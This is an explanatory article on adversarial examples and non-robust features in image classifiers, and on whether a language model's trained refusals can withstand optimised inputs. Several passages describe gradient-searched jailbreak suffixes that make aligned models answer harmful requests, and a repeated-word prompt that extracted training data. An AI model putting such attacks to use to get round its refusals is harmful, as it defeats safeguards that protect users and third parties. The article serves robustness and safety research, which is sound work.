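# Adversarial examples, non-robust features and whether a language model's values can withstand optimised inputs

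## What adversarial examples are, and what it would mean for values to have them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, using search, to make a machine-learning model err without changing the right answer. In the standard illustration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint speckle to a photograph of a panda (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). They computed the speckle from the image classifier they were attacking, GoogLeNet. No value in the picture changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence (Goodfellow and others, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, OpenAI, 2017).

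*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, introduced the term a year before the panda example. It then described a puzzle about computer vision. Developers now rely on training to make language models refuse to help with violence, fraud or weapons. A learned refusal, like a learned panda detector, is a function from inputs to outputs, so someone can search for inputs that make it fail. How much further the resemblance goes is an open question, and answering it requires some vocabulary from the image research.

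Researchers do not agree on a definition. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a broad one that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. He includes his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The definition above is narrower because it requires an altered input and an unchanged right answer. Neither definition requires the change to be invisible, which matters for text because a reader can see every change.

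Researchers can't ask a human judge whether the correct label still applies to every altered image, so they decide in advance which changes an attacker may make to an input. These changes are called the perturbation set. A common choice for small colour images lets each colour value of each pixel move by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255 (written 8/255, roughly three per cent of the range). A picture of a frog altered that little still shows a frog, so it keeps its label. Goodfellow calls this a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but a poor model of what real attackers do. The permitted pictures look alike, but there are a huge number of them. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and 17 permitted settings for each make about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures.

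### The attacker's search and the defender's reply

Every classifier in this work comes with a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the loss falls. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input so that the loss rises. With θ for the weights, x for the input, y for the right answer, δ for the change and S for the perturbation set, the attacker's problem is

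$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Trying every member of S is hopeless, but the attacker has a guide. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for all the pixels at once, the direction in which a slight change does the most damage. The panda attack took one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many. It starts from a random point inside the set, nudges every pixel a little in the damaging direction, pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the set, and repeats until the loss stops rising. (The name is confusing, since the loss goes up. The descent is on the loss with its sign reversed.)

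Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such tiny changes can be enough, using only a weighted sum. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then pushing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score will raise it by εmn. Random pushes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are of similar size, their total effect is typically nearer εm√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, so the computed push moves the score nearly 400 times as far as a typical random one. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but their designers build them to behave fairly linearly because that makes them easier to train.

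How well an attacker can follow the gradient depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most see the model's answers to chosen inputs, though Goodfellow complains that papers use "black-box" for very different amounts of access. Black-box attackers often rely on transfer, computing the attack on their own model and sending the result to the target.

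The best-known reply is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single objective with the attacker's problem inside it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

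The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimisation finds weights that keep the average loss over images (the 𝔼) low even under the worst perturbation in S. If the loss were small for every δ in S, no attack within the set could succeed. In practice, projected gradient descent only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and got very similar losses every time. They took this as a sign that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

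On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. A seven-step white-box attack within 8/255 cut accuracy to 50.0%, and a twenty-step attack cut it to 45.8%. When the attacker ran the seven-step version on an independently trained copy and transferred the results, accuracy was 64.2%. The defence helped a great deal, but an attacker with access to the network's weights could still make it misclassify about half the images.

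Training on random noise does little to protect a network from adversarial examples, so a defender has to search for the perturbations to train on. In the earlier experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error rate at 86 to 90%, while training on adversarial ones reduced it to 17.9%.

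### Where a language model's values come from

A language model learns how to behave in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, it learns to predict the next token, a word-sized piece of text, from hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of books, code and web pages. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text in the style of its sources. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that this includes their misinformation and abuse.

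Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a much smaller collection of requests paired with good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative replies, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and training shifts the language model's weights towards replies that the reward model scores highly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between such techniques and testing until the model meets their specification. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as teaching the network to simulate many characters, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant.

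None of these steps checks the model's internal states, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) observes of post-training, and the reward is based on the reply. That is a good reason to define values by conduct too, and to leave aside whether a model feels or believes anything. A value here is a learned disposition that steers a model's conduct across many situations. Most experiments use unwillingness to help with harm as their example.

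*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) measured such dispositions in 308,210 real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. It defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply, judged only from patterns in the replies. Using a language model to label the conversations, the study found 3,307 distinct values. Some, like transparency, appeared nearly everywhere, while many depended on context. "Harm prevention", for example, appeared mostly when Claude resisted a user, which it did strongly in 3.0% of the conversations. The sample contains only what people typed in one week of February 2025, so it is good evidence of how Claude usually behaved but provides almost none about how it would respond to inputs users didn't send.

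In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues used gradient-guided search to find adversarial suffixes, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). These fit the definition from image work fairly well, because the request is as harmful with the suffix as without it, so the right answer is still a refusal. The perturbation set for these attacks is something like "any twenty tokens after the request".

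### Average case and worst case

A model can have good values on average and bad ones in the worst case. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the average side precisely. Let D be a distribution over inputs, M the model, and C a test that returns 1 when an output is unacceptable. The average-case failure rate is then

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\right]$$

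The worst-case question is whether there is any x, regardless of D, for which C(M(x)) = 1. The corresponding property, input-level value robustness, is demanding because the model must act on its values for every possible input, without help from external filters or monitors.

Ordinary training lowers expected loss, which is an average, so an input that almost never comes up contributes almost nothing to it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this point and adds that heavy use can turn a rare failure into a certain one. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per request will happen once a day, on average, in a service that handles a billion requests a day.

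An attacker can choose the input distribution D rather than wait for a failure. Goodfellow notes that someone who has found a single mistake can repeatedly send the input that causes it. If D puts all its probability on one such input, the failure rate is 1, whatever it was before.

The small models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are 48,262²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁹³, possible suffixes of twenty tokens. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request with all but one in 10²⁰ of these suffixes appended. A tester who tried a million random suffixes a second would need about three million years, on average, to find one that made the model comply, even though about 5 × 10⁷³ of them would.

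If a billion random tests produced no failures, we could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a billion, but that would still allow some 10⁸⁵ bad suffixes. This doesn't prove that a given model has a bad suffix, since the rate of one in 10²⁰ was an assumption, but it does mean that no feasible amount of random testing can settle whether it has one. Wu and Hilton likewise object that sampling returns zero in nearly every run, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

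*Intriguing properties of neural networks* suggested that adversarial inputs might be like the rational numbers, vanishingly improbable yet close to every point. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones correctly when the number is irrational and wrongly when it is rational. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes every random test. Yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. The same paper raises the question of why a network would learn such a strange rule. One influential answer, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary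 data but that a small change can reverse.

A complication peculiar to language models is that they usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can be refused on one try and answered on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), repeated sampling from supposedly safe models eventually produced a harmful reply to many more requests than a single try had. Whether a harmful reply occurs therefore depends on chance both in which input arrives and in which reply the model samples. When considering the worst case, a bad input is best understood as one that makes a harmful reply likely.

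### Existence, cost and mechanism

People who say that a model's values are breakable may mean that an input exists that makes the model behave badly, that somebody can find one with a realistic amount of effort, or that the input acts on the values themselves rather than on another part of the model. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others, and people often conflate them when arguing about robust values.

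A defence can make adversarial examples harder to find without removing any of them. OpenAI offers a thought experiment about a classifier that used to report probabilities and now reports only its top answer. The attacker no longer has a gradient to follow, because a tiny change to the image no longer changes the output. But the classifier still gives the wrong answer for every image it misclassified before. The errors may not even be much harder to find, since the attacker can train a substitute model that does have a gradient and transfer the attack to the original.

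Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, similarly distinguishes a vulnerability from an exploit. In a Harvard lecture written up by the student Ege Cakar, he gave the example of a prompt that asked ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly, which made it output pieces of its training data. A monitor that stops such repetition blocks the exploit, but the vulnerability remains because the memorised data is still in the weights.

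How hard bad inputs are to find matters as well as whether they exist. Cryptographers accept that every cipher has a key that opens it. They promise only that finding the key will take a huge number of attempts, on the order of 2¹²⁸ for a modern cipher, and nobody calls the cipher broken because the key exists. A language model whose bad inputs were that hard to find would be safe from its users for every practical purpose, even though it lacked input-level value robustness in the strict sense. Machine learning is nowhere near this standard. In a half-joking table from the same lecture, the field calls a system secure when an attack works about half the time.

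How long it takes to find a failure also depends on the search method, so the failure's rarity is a poor guide to how long a determined search will take. Wu and Hilton studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in three small language models, using more than four billion random samples per model and input type to measure those probabilities. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of these outputs even once. Methods that used gradients to search for inputs gave the best estimates.

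It is harder to determine how a suffix makes a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. The suffix may have changed how the network represents the request, so that it no longer registers as harmful. It may have left that representation intact but blocked the step from there to a refusal. Or, if Marks and colleagues are right about characters, it may have displaced the Assistant, so that the network continues the text as somebody else. If values are defined by conduct, all three are failures of the value, because the disposition did not steer what the model did. But they need different repairs, and only some of them resemble what happens to the panda. The text of a successful suffix does little to show which of them occurred. When a student asked whether Carlini's team had analysed the resulting tokens, Carlini replied, in Cakar's paraphrase, that one can try to read the tea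 leaves, but that it is very hard to form a clean, refutable hypothesis.

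## Experiments on images: are adversarial changes real patterns or quirks of one network?

People learn about as little from looking at the speckle on the panda as Carlini's team learned from the tokens of a successful suffix. But images allow a test that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the speckle. If the speckle contains a real pattern that goes with gibbons in ordinary photographs, even though people can't see it, a second network should be able to learn something about gibbons from speckled pictures alone. The second network should learn nothing about them if the speckle only exploits a quirk of GoogLeNet's weights. Ilyas and colleagues built their 2019 study around this kind of test, and researchers have argued about the results ever since.

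### Useful features and robustly useful ones

The test needs a definition of "pattern" that doesn't rely on human eyesight. Ilyas and colleagues call any function f that turns an input into a number a feature, and rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Furriness could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixels that nobody can interpret. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

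$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

which means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has picked the worst change in the perturbation set S for every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in S}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. Ordinary training rewards only the first condition, so the loss falls when the network uses a feature that helps predict the label, even if that feature is non-robust.

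### A toy case with one strong cue and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described a case simple enough to work out by hand. Each input has one strong cue, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak cues, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for one class and −η for the other.

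Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. A single weak cue has the right sign only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean. A classifier that uses the average is therefore right about 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong cue.

Suppose an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.04. That is much smaller than the noise in each weak cue, and far too small to turn +1 into −1. But it moves the mean of the average from 0.02 to −0.02, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 2.3%.

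| What the classifier uses | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cue only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak cues | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination for unaltered inputs | 99.2% | about 10% |

No classifier can avoid this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong cue is right with probability p, and a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is at most e, its accuracy under attack is at most e·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, that limit is 19e, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs classifies at most 19% of attacked inputs correctly.

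The reason is that the classifier can't distinguish some unaltered Bs from As that the attacker has shifted. In both cases, the strong cue points to class A and the weak cues point to class B. One in twenty unaltered Bs looks like this because its strong cue is misleading, and so do nineteen in twenty shifted As. The shift gives an A's weak cues exactly the same distribution as a B's, so the classifier couldn't tell the two apart even with more training data. If it answers A for these inputs, each percentage point of ordinary error it accepts raises its accuracy under attack by at most nineteen points.

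However, results from toy problems do not always hold for real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a similar problem in which a classifier reaches perfect test accuracy even though an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered its training data so that almost all of it is mislabelled. This does not happen with the photographs in CIFAR-10. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real pictures contain anything like the 10,000 weak cues.

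### Rebuilding the photographs without the fragile features

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to strip the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. They used the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network, which is the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. For each training image, say a frog, they took another image at random, perhaps a truck, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same numbers in that layer as the frog did. They labelled the result "frog". The new image was meant to contain the frog features that a robust network uses, while any other features would come from the randomly chosen truck and so be useless for predicting the label.

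They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested it on the original test images. Here the attacker's budget limits the length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1). A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each colour value by a little over two steps out of 255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks up to 0.25 | Attacks up to 0.5 |
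|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The last row is the control. It used the same rebuilding procedure with an ordinary network as the template and produced no robustness, so the procedure itself doesn't protect. The third row is surprising because the network was trained without any attacks, yet withstood nearly half of the weaker ones. Changing only the data reduced vulnerability, so the ordinary training method can't be the only cause. But the gap between 21.9% and 70.9% is large, and later researchers emphasised it.

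### Pictures with the wrong labels

The second experiment tests more directly whether adversarial changes contain real patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and chose a target class for each training image. They used projected gradient descent to alter each image until the network assigned it to that class, limiting the change to a length of 0.5 so that a cat still looked like a cat. Then they replaced the correct labels with the target labels and trained a fresh network on these images alone. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. They tested the fresh network on the normal test set, which has unaltered images and correct labels.

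They either gave each image a random target class or moved its label one place along the list of ten classes, so that every cat was labelled a deer. A network with normal training scored 95.3% on the test. The network trained on random targets scored 63.3%, and the one trained on shifted labels scored 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, the corresponding scores were 96.6%, 87.9% and 64.4%.

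The training set with shifted labels gives stronger evidence. Everything a person can see in it points consistently to the wrong answer, so a network that learned from visible shapes would call the test cats deer. When the researchers tested the network trained on this set against shifted test labels, it matched only 16.2% of them. They also built a shifted training set using an adversarially trained network instead of the ordinary one. Attacks on such a network don't yield strongly predictive non-robust features, so a new network trained on this set should have only the visible shapes to learn from. It matched 5.8% of the correct test labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones.

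The result has held up. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) ran the random-target version on five sets of medical images. The networks did well above chance on all five, including 59.2% on pathology slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). Non-robust features can also fail without an attacker. On the pathology slides, adversarial training, which makes a network mostly avoid these features, lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded slides from 24.9% to 45.8%.

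A feature that is useful on average can mislead a network about a particular picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone on 4.3%. When the researchers filtered fine detail out of the photographs in that 4.3%, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly, which suggests that the detail had been misleading it. The 4.3% probably overstates the effect, since any two separately trained networks will disagree about some pictures.

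### Transfer, and what counts as a small change

Non-robust features would explain why attacks transfer between networks. If the speckle on the panda changes a pattern that really does predict "gibbon", then any network that has learned the same pattern from similar photographs will make the same mistake. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each on a shifted-label set built from a ResNet-50, and separately measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each design. The attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the mislabelled pictures. Five designs are weak evidence for a correlation, but its direction was the one the hypothesis predicted.

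They also conclude, more philosophically, that robustness is a standard people bring to the task. A loss function gives a network no reason to prefer ears to any other pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. People call a change small because they can't see it, but the same change may be large when measured against the data.

For two classes whose data form bell-shaped clouds, this can be made exact. The yardstick that suits such data is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step in each direction relative to how much the data vary in that direction. If the data have a standard deviation of 0.01 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of 0.03 is huge in the first and trivial in the second, though a ruler laid across pixel space gives the same length for both. Let σ₁ to σ_d be the variances of the data along its d main directions, and let C be a charge that the attacker pays for the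 length of a change. The attacker then adds this much to the loss of an ordinarily trained classifier:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^{2}-d$$

Directions in which the data vary less contribute more to the sum. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when the variances are equal, which is when the two measures agree.

This leaves open whether a robust network must give up accuracy. It must in the toy case of Tsipras and colleagues, because the strong cue is wrong one time in twenty. But Ilyas and colleagues drew an example with two features that both predict the label, only one of which is fragile. Many boundaries in that example separate the classes perfectly, and any standard loss function leads to one that is accurate but fragile. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the fragile feature, which it doesn't need, and the result is perfectly accurate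 and perfectly robust. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%. That drop could come from a forced trade-off, but it may equally reflect limits of the training method.

### Leaks, loose definitions and plain bugs

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the study, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered each one in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

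Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that robust features had leaked into the random-target experiment. For example, a robust feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random gives it zero correlation with the new label. But an attack that pushes each picture towards its target class also moves this feature slightly towards the target, creating a faint correlation that a network could learn from. To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on the real test set when trained on the random-target set, well above chance, and 6.81%, below chance, when trained on the shifted set.

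Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the shifted set for this reason. When all cats are labelled "deer", the robust features are strongly associated with the wrong answer, and a small change to the image can't break that association. Goh agrees that the shifted result stands. But the leak does weaken the random-target figures, including those of Mouton and colleagues, who used no shifted labels.

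Goh's second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), identifies a problem with the definition of such features. For a linear feature, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus a penalty for sensitivity. If we blend a robust, useful feature with a very sensitive one that predicts nothing, the blend can still correlate with the label, while the penalty pushes its robust usefulness below zero. The blend then counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though its useful part is robust. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but answer that such blends can't explain the shifted-label result. An attack would change only the sensitive part, so the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on the real test, yet it scored 43.7%. The experiment therefore supports more than the definition expresses, but nobody in the exchange had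 a definition that separates these blends from features whose useful part is itself fragile.

The comment that looked most damaging was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design from different random starting points. He then searched for changes to images that would make the first network choose the target class while the other ten still gave the right answer. With each colour value changed by at most 8/255, the search succeeded on 98.6% of images. Ordinary attacks carried over to a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time, but these attacks did so only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images, the new network scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. It had learned only to give the visible shapes their wrong names, so the adversarial changes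 were bugs specific to the first network.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features in the data, telling all-black squares from all-white ones. Each pixel has a little noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 squares until it had memorised even the wrong labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data.

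Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples are features, and that fixing the bugs would therefore leave the problem in place. They also took the failed retraining as support. A new network learned nothing from examples built not to transfer, as one would expect if transfer comes from shared features.

Nakkiran also reran the original shifted-label experiment with ordinary attacks at 8/255, though this result got less attention. The new network scored 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found 43.7% and 16.2%. In both experiments the network learned from the adversarial changes, but which kind of feature has more influence when the two kinds conflict evidently depends on the settings of the attack and the training.

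### Features that only some training methods use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a pattern shouldn't count as real just because it helps one kind of learner. The networks in the experiments so far all learned from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues used the rebuilding procedure to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained networks on them with three methods that don't use labels. One method learns to match two distorted copies of the same picture, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes added noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on top of what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original pictures.

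The worst ratio across all the methods was 0.791 for pictures with robust features and 0.307 for pictures with non-robust features. Guessing alone would give a little over 0.1. In the original study, the two kinds of picture had looked about equally useful with labelled training. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different network designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to a training method.

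The measurements limit the explanation of transfer, because they show that sharing data isn't enough for two networks to share a weakness. It is more doubtful that they show the patterns aren't real, since a faint pattern that predicts labels is a fact about the photographs whether or not a given method picks it up. Training without labels does little to favour a pattern that is useful only for predicting them, and training a network to fill in missing patches rewards getting the large shapes and colours right. Engstrom and colleagues allowed for something like this in 2019, when they denied that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset and suggested that only some network designs might be able to learn the features. The point matters for any comparison with language models, which do most of their learning without human labels.

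### Measuring the mix

If both features and bugs exist, the next thing to ask is how much of an ordinary attack is which. Crawford and colleagues score each successful attack by its effect on bystanders. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and average the copies' answers, giving a combined classifier f̃. The score compares its answers before and after the attack, using the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS), a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

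$$\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between unaltered images of the two classes}}$$

At a score of 1, the copies respond as if the picture had really changed class. At a score near 0, their outputs hardly change, so the attack has found a bug in one network. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10.

| Budget per colour value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
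|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

The weakest attacks on an ordinary network mostly exploit bugs, but the standard 8/255 attack almost never does. Flipping a feature takes a larger perturbation than exploiting a bug, but once the limit is high enough, gradient search flips features instead. With an adversarially trained network, this shift from bugs to features happens at much larger limits.

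The middle column is the most useful evidence that these are separate weaknesses, because it shows that a defence can reduce one without reducing the other. Sharpness-aware training, which searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little, removed many of the bugs. But the average push needed to flip a feature stayed at 0.013 per colour value, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

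The score counts whatever transfers between copies as a feature of the data, so a quirk shared by every network of one design would also be counted as one. Crawford and colleagues checked this assumption in two ways. First, they retrained on examples made not to transfer, which again failed, with accuracy of 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for shifted ones. Second, they flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the attacked pictures at random. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false class 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones went back to the right answer.

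Li and colleagues also retested the robustified pictures. A network with ordinary training on those pictures kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks of 3/255, against 83.2% for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255 it kept 2.0%, against 61.6%. Moving all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, more than three times the largest that Ilyas and colleagues tried, so the 2.0% figure doesn't refute their 2019 result. At the 2019 budget of 0.5, Li and colleagues used a stronger suite of attacks, AutoAttack, and still measured 18.9%, not far below the original 21.9%. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) reports only about 5% for a small network at a budget of 0.25, and attributes the discrepancy to overconfident outputs, which leave simpler attacks without a usable gradient. Li and colleagues point out that this work left out the random flips and crops normally used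 in such training, which make a large difference. The robustified pictures do give some protection against small changes, but very little against the standard 8/255 attack.

Bugs don't seem to be the main reason for the shortfall, although a network trained on pictures without fragile features could still have accidental weak spots. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10. Most flipped features, even though the network's training pictures were supposed to contain only robust ones. Crawford and colleagues explain that a robust feature can be assembled from many fragile parts, and that a network with ordinary training is free to learn those parts. The pictures therefore don't determine which features a network will find in them. This undercuts the simple idea of a dataset with its non-robust features filtered out, but it doesn't affect the wrong-label experiments.

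### What retraining can reveal

In the wrong-label experiments, a trained network was involved in producing every label, and a second network can learn a lot from such labels. For *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, had it label the training images, and kept just the 18,768 that it got wrong, without altering any pixels. A new network trained on these mistakes alone scored 49.7% on the real test, compared with 43.7% from shifted labels. Wallace also had a network that recognises handwritten digits assign digits to pictures of clothing. A second network trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels then identified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concludes that the speckle isn't needed, and that the second network is partly copying the first through its errors.

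Engstrom and colleagues reply that this kind of copying is what they mean by learning features. A half-trained network may have learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, and so label a horse in a meadow a frog. A second network trained on that mistake learns to link green with frogs, and it scores well because the link is real. Engstrom and colleagues add that the labels on Nakkiran's images also match the first network's answers, yet a new network can't learn the task from those images. So matching labels aren't enough, and something about ordinary attacks must explain the difference.

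*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a geometric explanation that doesn't need hidden features. In this model, natural images lie on a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. The network's boundary runs close to the sheet, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the pictures of guacamole. An attack pushes each cat down through the boundary and each guacamole up through it, leaving each image about as far from the boundary as it started, but on the other side. If a new network is trained with the lowered cats labelled "guacamole" and the raised guacamoles labelled "cat", its boundary has to be in nearly the same place, so it classifies the original cats as cats. This explains the 43.7% without supposing that the downward push has anything to do with guacamole. But the model seems to predict that Nakkiran's images should work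 too, since they also lie just across the first network's boundary.

Successful retraining is therefore good evidence that ordinary attacks carry information that other networks can use, and Nakkiran's failed retraining is good evidence that some attacks carry none. But neither result shows what the information is. A score of 43.7% could come from a subtle fur texture, a trace of background colour, or a direction in pixel space that can't be described in words. Test scores also don't show whether a pattern is one that every network would learn from the photographs or one that becomes fragile because of how a network stores it. Superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, is one way that could happen. Researchers have to measure the network's internal representations to separate the two cases.

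## Studies of internal representations: vulnerability from overlapping concepts

Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called activations, and the length of the list is the layer's dimension. Interpretability researchers, who study what activations represent, have found many concepts that correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. For example, more fur in a picture moves its activations further along a "fur" direction. Researchers usually call these concepts features, but this section uses "concept" to distinguish them from the patterns in photographs studied in the wrong-label experiments.

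A layer with n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but networks often need to represent more than n concepts. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The image classifier ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. Some of the directions must therefore overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why networks can still work despite the overlap. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and any given input contains few of the concepts, so most overlaps have no effect most of the time.

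An attacker can search for inputs where the overlaps between concepts matter. A network could then be fragile even if every pattern it learned from the photographs were robust, because the weakness would come from how it stores its concepts.

### How negligible overlaps add up

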